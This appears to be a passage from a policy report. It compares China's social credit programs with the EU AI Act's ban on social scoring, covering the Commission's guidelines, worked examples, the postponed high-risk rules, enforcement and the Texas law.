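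The students' average support for the social credit system was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about its use for repression lowered support by 12%, to roughly 6.6, with a larger drop among students who got their news only from state media. Learning about its use for public order did not raise support, probably because the students had already heard that message. The researchers also read 646 state media reports on social credit and found that 2.8% were negative. Only one sentence, in one article, touched on political repression. In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, support was higher among those who had learned about the system from state media.

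Elite students are not typical citizens, and even the informed group still supported the system on balance. But the experiment shows that some of the approval depended on people not knowing about the system's repressive use. At least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes.

Li and Kostka interviewed 44 people about voluntary local schemes for *Accepting but not engaging with it*. Most viewed the schemes favorably but did not take part. Some had not heard of their city's scheme, and others thought the rewards were too dull to justify the effort of keeping up a good score. Interviewees also worried about privacy and whether the algorithms were accurate and fair. A sample of 44 can't show how common each reason was, but the interviews help explain how approval can be 80% when hardly anyone takes part.

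### Weak scores and strong lists

The pilots can be read as a collection of weak local experiments. Few cities scored people, few residents noticed, and MERICS reported in 2022 that pilots that used points to push people to do more than the law required had ended or become voluntary. Daum considers the scores mere propaganda for honest behavior.

The other reading focuses on the blacklists. Chen, Lin and Liu, in *Rule of Trust*, reject the popular myths about social credit but still see dangers in how the state gathers information, shares it, labels people and has many agencies punish them together. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that nobody can know whether a court judgment is fair when the courts put the party's security first. On this view, a list that only enforces judgments can still be a tool of political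 control. Publishing the names also shames people in front of neighbors and employers, a punishment that no judge has weighed.

The two readings mostly concern different programs, and each is largely right about its own. There is good evidence that city points had little effect, except on public employees and people like Gao. There is also good evidence that blacklists restrict people, since officials blocked millions of ticket purchases. No study shows how many people were on the courts' list because of politically motivated judgments, so the charge of political control rests on the nature of the courts and on the petitioning rules, which are direct evidence of it in at least ten places.

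The courts' list is also better justified than Rongcheng's points. Stopping someone from buying luxuries while they evade a debt is clearly connected to the offense, whereas lowering someone's grade for complaining to the government and then refusing them a subsidy is not.

AI could strengthen both kinds of program. *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (IANS, 2026) reports that Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, warned about this in a Chinese journal in October 2026. Lin accepts that the current system is fragmented and that AI ratings could help governments direct resources. For example, a platform in Anhui province combines official data to find low-income people and deliver aid better, much as Hans de Zwart had proposed for Amsterdam. But Lin warns that poor data and opaque models could produce unfair ratings,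 and that detailed profiles built from people's digital traces could turn risk management into surveillance of behavior. Such ratings may affect people's health care, loans and access to government programs even if their formal rights don't change.

Lin is warning about what could happen, and the 2019 websites showed almost no AI. But the early schemes stayed small partly because of the labor they required. One village used ten people like Yang Qiuyun to record what residents did. If software did that work from payment, traffic and social media records, labor would no longer limit what officials could count, and the limit would have to come from the national lists of permitted data and sanctions.

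## The European Union's ban on social scoring

China's central government limited scoring with lists of permitted data and sanctions, while the European Union wrote a general test into the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, meaning the use of AI to evaluate people over time when this leads to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to their conduct. Social scoring is one of nine practices the act prohibits, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* web page, and the ban has applied since February 2, 2025.

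Two days after that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of the ban in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. They are still the most detailed interpretation available, and national authorities will probably start from them.

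### The 2021 draft

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was narrower. It covered only public authorities and those acting for them, and only scores that rated people's "trustworthiness". The act never mentions China, but press coverage widely linked the draft to Chinese social credit, and an EU advisory committee cited the Chinese practice as a worrying example. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the ban in June 2021, warning that social scoring can lead to discrimination, as FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts. (FPF, the Future of Privacy Forum, is a think tank.)

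The final text dropped both limits, so the ban now covers lenders, insurers, landlords and employers as well as governments, and it applies to scores for any purpose. Lawmakers may have come to see private scoring as equally dangerous and "trustworthiness" as too vague. They may also have realized that the national score they feared did not exist in China.

"Trustworthiness" was a poor definition, but it pointed to scores that judge people's character. With the word removed, the definition of a social score covers almost any score about people, and the other conditions have to separate the harmful ones from the rest.

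### The conditions

The ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
3. It does so on the basis of their social behavior, or of personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
4. The resulting score leads to worse treatment of a person or group, or could do so.
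5. The worse treatment occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior.

The first four conditions exclude fairly little. The European Commission accepts a number, a ranking or a label as a score. Social behavior can include paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics can include income, address, health and type of car. The time condition mainly excludes one-off ratings based on a single situation. A credit file that covers several years easily meets it, even if the lender looks at the file only once.

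The ban generally does not cover scores given to companies, so it would not apply to the company files that make up much of China's social credit system. It does cover a company's score if that score combines scores of its staff and directly affects them. Customers' star ratings of a person are not covered unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate that person.

Worse treatment can fall under the ban without causing measurable harm. The European Commission gives the example of an agency that singles people out for extra inspections because it suspects fraud. A welfare office therefore can't escape the ban by arguing that it only uses its score to choose whom to investigate. Adding a human decision-maker doesn't help either if the score still plays a sufficiently important role. The ban also covers a company that supplies scores to others, in line with the SCHUFA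 judgment on credit bureaus. SafeRent's argument that landlords made the final decision would probably fail under the ban.

The two halves of the fifth condition apply separately, so a score built entirely on relevant data can still be illegal if its consequences are too severe. Suppose a car insurer tracks a driver's speeding and finds that the speeding raises expected claims from €400 to €500 a year. A premium increase of about 25% would match the extra cost, while doubling the premium would not.

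Under the text, however, the treatment is judged against the behavior "or its gravity", and gravity is not the same as cost. A habit such as driving home after a night shift can be expensive without being bad. American lawmakers had the same difficulty with insurance scores when they asked both whether the scores predicted claims and whether people deserved their premiums. The EU ban leaves room to object that treatment is undeserved, but the Commission has not explained how to weigh gravity against cost.

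### Examples of banned and permitted scores

The European Commission illustrates the ban with cases, which it calls indicative because each real system needs its own assessment.

| Score | Data behind it | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office selects returns for inspection | Income and assets, but also social habits and internet connections | Banned |
| Welfare agency estimates fraud risk | Spouse's nationality, behavior on social platforms, performance at work | Banned |
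| Job center decides who gets help | Age and education, but also marital status, chronic illness and addiction | Banned |
| City rates residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits | Too little volunteering, late library books, rubbish put out on the wrong day | Banned |
| Life insurer refuses people or raises premiums | Bank spending unrelated to eligibility | Banned |
| Credit agency decides on a housing loan | Unrelated personal characteristics | Banned |
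| Lender assesses creditworthiness | Income, expenses and other financial circumstances | Allowed if it follows consumer law |
| Car insurer raises a premium | Speeding recorded by a device in the car | Allowed if proportionate |
| Online shop offers faster refunds | Long purchase history, few returns | Allowed |
| Authorities decide on refugees' resettlement or employment | Behavior in a refugee camp | Allowed if migration law is followed |

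The Commission notes that the job center resembles Poland's abandoned profiling of unemployed people. The city is imaginary but closely resembles Rongcheng, including in its points for volunteering.

In another of the Commission's examples of banned scoring, a tax authority sorts child benefit recipients into categories such as gross negligence, using low income and dual nationality, then stops their payments and denies them ordinary repayment plans. The example matches the outline of the Dutch childcare scandal, where much of the harm came from the repayment rules rather than the score. US credit law regulates the records, reasons and grounds for a decision, but has few rules about how severe the consequences of a low score may be. The EU ban does cover severity, so an authority could act against a score that ruins people over small mistakes, even if the score is fairly accurate.

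Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been legal under the ban. It used data such as assets and past benefit claims, left out nationality, and led to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty. The Commission says agencies may use relevant, lawfully collected data to look for benefit fraud. Smart Check's uneven errors would have fallen under discrimination law and the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are allowed under conditions.

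### How close the life insurer is to American practice

In the banned practice, a life insurer gets spending and other financial information from a bank, and an AI system uses it to recommend higher premiums or refusals. American car and home insurers lawfully use credit records in a similar way. In both cases, information about how a person handles money affects the price of insurance against something else.

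The American practice differs in that it concerns cars and homes, uses records of borrowing rather than spending, and has explicit permission in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The European Commission also assumes that the bank data are unrelated to the applicant's eligibility for life insurance, which a real insurer would dispute. An American insurer could cite the FTC's finding that drivers with low scores cost more in claims.

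A European authority could accept that finding and still object. Under the Commission's reading, the authority would consider whether there is an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose, and whether the use goes against people's reasonable expectations. Few people who pay a credit card bill late expect their car insurance to cost more, and the FTC could not explain the connection.

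The best explanation so far for why credit scores predict insurance claims is that people without savings claim for damage that richer people pay for themselves. This relates the score to insurance, but it also suggests that insurers who use it charge people for being poor. The score could therefore pass the test of relatedness but fail the test of justification. An American-style insurance score built with machine learning would face serious legal risk in the EU, though no authority or court has yet considered one.

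### Who decides what is unrelated

A developer keeps an input in a model because it predicts the outcome. If prediction were enough to make data "related", this half of the condition would apply only to badly built models. At the German furniture shop, for example, ten facts about customers' website visits together predicted default about as well as a credit bureau score did, so they would count as related. "Unrelated" must therefore mean something other than "uncorrelated", and somebody has to judge which uses of data are acceptable.

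The Commission's examples show how much judgment it takes to decide whether data is "unrelated" to a decision. The Commission treats chronic illness as having no apparent connection to whether an unemployed person should get help finding work. A statistician would expect chronic illness to predict how long someone stays out of work, and a doctor might see it as a reason to offer more help. Yet the Commission accepts a refugee's behavior in a camp as relevant to decisions about employment. Excluding chronic illness protects people from having their health counted against them. That is a good reason to exclude it, but it is a moral reason, and calling the data "unrelated" obscures this.

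The EU consumer credit directive that took effect in November 2026 limits creditworthiness assessments to necessary and proportionate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It forbids lenders to use information from social networks or special categories of personal data, such as health and religion. A lender can't consider an applicant's online friendships, even if they predict repayment well. The directive leaves some cases open, since a lender might argue that owning an expensive phone is evidence of a person's economic circumstances.

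Where no such law exists, the company decides first, when it chooses whether to launch the system. A national authority may later disagree, and the courts make the final decision. Until the Court of Justice rules, authorities in different countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same score.

### Rewards as punishment for others

China's list of sanctions does not cover rewards, but the EU ban may. The European Commission notes that preferential treatment for some people implies less favorable treatment of others, and names priority for housing as an example.

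If 400 people apply for 100 subsidized apartments by lottery, each has a 25% chance. If the city instead reserves 50 apartments for the 100 applicants with the highest scores, their chance rises to 50%, and the other 300 compete for the remaining 50 with a chance of about 17%. The score leaves those 300 applicants worse off, even though the city has punished nobody.

The online shop in the table is different because its other customers keep the standard refund process. A reward hurts others most when it comes out of a fixed supply. Ride-hailing is harder to classify. A platform that offers its best-paid trips to highly rated drivers leaves the worse-paid trips for other drivers, and it may combine the ratings with other data in an AI system. But it could defend the practice, because passengers' ratings of a driver are plainly related to the job.

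Some critics conclude that the condition of worse treatment excludes no scoring system that rations a service, since every such system leaves someone worse off. They are largely right. But the Commission's broad reading of the condition stops companies from avoiding the ban by relabeling a penalty as a missing reward, and the fifth condition still protects ordinary loyalty schemes.

### Points tables

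The ban covers only AI systems, which the act defines partly by their ability to infer from input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The ban would probably not cover Rongcheng's scheme, which came closest to what Europeans feared, because officials chose the point values themselves. It would probably not cover a computerized version either, as long as people alone had set the points.

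It is less clear whether conventional credit scorecards count as AI, because developers use data to set the points, but the finished table only adds them up. A regulator could decide either way, depending on whether it considers how the table was made or how it works. Two lenders whose systems produce nearly identical scores could have different obligations if one used a scorecard and the other a neural network.

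The ban covers only AI systems, so a person whom a spreadsheet has scored unfairly can't rely on it. This gives governments and companies a reason to choose cruder tools, which can do as much damage as a sophisticated model. SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, gave points for each risk indicator. Other laws partly fill the gap. The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not a company uses AI, and a court in The Hague stopped SyRI on human rights grounds before the AI Act existed.

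### Justifying a score

When an authority checks a system, the European Commission expects the provider (the company that supplies it) and the deployer (the organization that uses it) to show that the scoring is legitimate. They should explain how the system works and where its data come from. They should also show that they use only lawfully collected data related to the setting, that the system performs as intended, and that any worse treatment of people is justified and proportionate.

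American law puts much of the burden of proof on the person who was scored, who rarely has the data to meet it. Under the European Commission's approach, the Dutch state's refusal to show its SyRI model even to the court would count against the state.

The rule matters only once an authority starts a check, and it is not in the text of the ban. A court might decide that an authority must prove a violation before imposing a large fine.

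A recital also exempts evaluations that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. Critics find this circular, because the open question is whether adding AI to a familiar practice makes it unlawful. According to the Commission, the exemption is most likely to apply where a law specifies which data are relevant and ensures that the treatment is proportionate, as the credit directive does in part.

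Such an exemption could tempt governments to legalize their own scoring. The SyRI law specified its data and purposes, so on paper it did some of what the Commission asks for. As a safeguard, national laws must themselves comply with EU law, including its fundamental rights, but the SyRI case shows that a court may take years to enforce this.

### A narrow ban or a flexible one

Critics of the ban argue that nobody can tell how far it reaches. "Social behavior" covers nearly everything people do, relatedness and proportionality are matters of degree, and the Commission repeatedly falls back on case-by-case assessment. The ban could cover most scoring in Europe or almost none of it, depending on how broadly it is read.

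The critics prefer a narrow reading of the ban, combined with ordinary regulation. Data protection law already gives people rights to information and review, and regulators could add audits of data and algorithms. For scores with serious consequences, governments could publish catalogs of permitted data and uses, as China does, and update them regularly. Companies would then know in advance what they may do, and the public could debate each entry. They concede that fixed catalogs would prevent AI from using much of the information that makes it accurate.

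They also suggest that authorities should not apply the ban to experimental scores that only show people how they are doing. The ban's wording already exempts most of these scores, because a score that does not lead to worse treatment does not meet the fourth condition.

When the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on the ban, CAIDP, an AI policy advocacy group, urged it to keep the ban unambiguous and without loopholes. Other respondents argued that transparency alone does not prevent unfair outcomes and that social scores can reinforce themselves, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*.

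The best defense of the flexible wording is that a fixed list of banned inputs would quickly become outdated. Few legislators would have thought to list the furniture shop's website data, but a general test can cover such data without a new law. It can also cover a government that scores people for a purpose nobody foresaw, whereas the quality of a catalog like China's depends on the government that writes it.

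The Dutch childcare scandal also gives reason to doubt the critics' trust in existing data protection law, because enforcement came years after the harm.

The critics have a stronger case about lenders and insurers, which make millions of similar decisions and can reasonably expect to know the rules beforehand. The consumer credit directive shows that the EU can combine the two approaches, with a list of permitted data for a well-understood use and the ban for everything else. A similar law for insurance would settle more clearly than individual rulings whether spending records may affect premiums.

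### The high-risk category

Scoring systems that the ban doesn't cover often fall into the act's high-risk category, which includes AI that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI that prices life and health insurance. The act requires these systems to have risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and monitoring, and some users must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

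These duties resemble the safeguards that were missing in Rotterdam, which never ran its own bias test. Under the European Commission's reading, meeting them may also help show that a score falls outside the ban on social scoring.

The category has gaps. The European Commission's first annual review of the act's lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), describes a 2025 consultation that drew 547 responses. Some respondents pointed out that the list does not clearly cover tenant screening or access to services such as telecoms and utilities. The list also includes life and health insurance but not car or home insurance, two of the fields where American evidence of scoring's effects is strongest. The Commission said it would monitor the area and collect evidence of harm before proposing changes.

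The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national oversight bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties for systems that control access to essential services now start on December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay also covers credit assessment.

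Systems already in use get longer. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, summarizes the transitional rules.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Reaches the market on or after December 2, 2027 | From the start |
| Private company's system already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Public authority's system already on the market by then | After such a change, and by August 2, 2030 at the latest |

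A bank could therefore launch a credit model in 2027 and avoid the duties until it redesigns the model. Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change. A welfare office with an old fraud model could keep using it without the safeguards until the summer of 2030.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticizes the amending law for delaying and softening obligations without a robust impact assessment, and the Commission for relying heavily on discussions with industry. Lawmakers had a legitimate reason for the delay, because companies can't easily prove compliance with standards that don't exist. But the delay also weakens the ban. Until the obligations apply, authorities will find it harder to check a suspicious score, because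 its maker may not have the documentation that the obligations would require.

One change in the new law makes it easier to test scores for bias. Testing a score for bias against an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it, and European law tightly restricts the use of such data. The European Union had already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The new law extends this permission to organizations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. American lenders, by contrast, generally may not record race outside the mortgage market.

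### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, which matters because many of the Commission's examples of banned practices involve governments.

No authority appears to have enforced the social scoring ban yet. FPF reported in March 2026 that nobody had announced any enforcement, and no case seems to have become public since. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because authorities can investigate without announcing it.

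The slow start is partly due to the law's own timetable. The European Commission noted in May 2026 that the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from August 2, 2026, and that countries were still designating the authorities responsible. FPF dates the enforcement provisions a year earlier, probably because the act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, while the chapter on authorities' inspection powers followed in August 2026. For the ban's first 18 months, companies and agencies had to obey it although hardly anyone was equipped to enforce it.

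Most member states that took part in the Commission's review saw no need to change the list of banned practices, mainly because they had no experience with it. Only slightly more than 10% of respondents to the public consultation proposed further bans. The critics' fear of an overbroad ban also remains untested for lack of cases. The ban may still have changed behavior, since a company can drop a risky score on its lawyers' advice without leaving a public record.

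### Bans elsewhere

UNESCO, a United Nations agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 that opposes using AI for social scoring. Germany and Italy had proposed the wording with China in mind, but China accepted it, probably because it did not think its own system fit the description.

Texas has a binding ban that borrows much of the EU's wording. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits government bodies from using AI to evaluate people by their social behavior or personal characteristics with the intent to assign a social score, if this leads or may lead to worse treatment in an unrelated setting or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Unlike the EU ban, it also lists the violation of a right under the constitution or other law as a prohibited outcome.

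| | EU | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Public bodies and private companies | Government bodies |
| Intent to assign a social score | Not required | Required |
| Evaluation over a period of time | Required | Not required |
| Enforcement | National authorities | State attorney general |

The Texas law covers only governments, which was one of the limits that the EU dropped from its 2021 draft. Its intent requirement may narrow it further, because a welfare office could argue that it meant to detect fraud, not to assign a social score. The attorney general must also give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

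The Texas law still lets insurers use credit-based insurance scores, although the state's insurance commissioner had left the question of banning them to the legislature. An insurer that used similar data in the EU might have to show a national authority why a late credit card payment should affect the price of car insurance.
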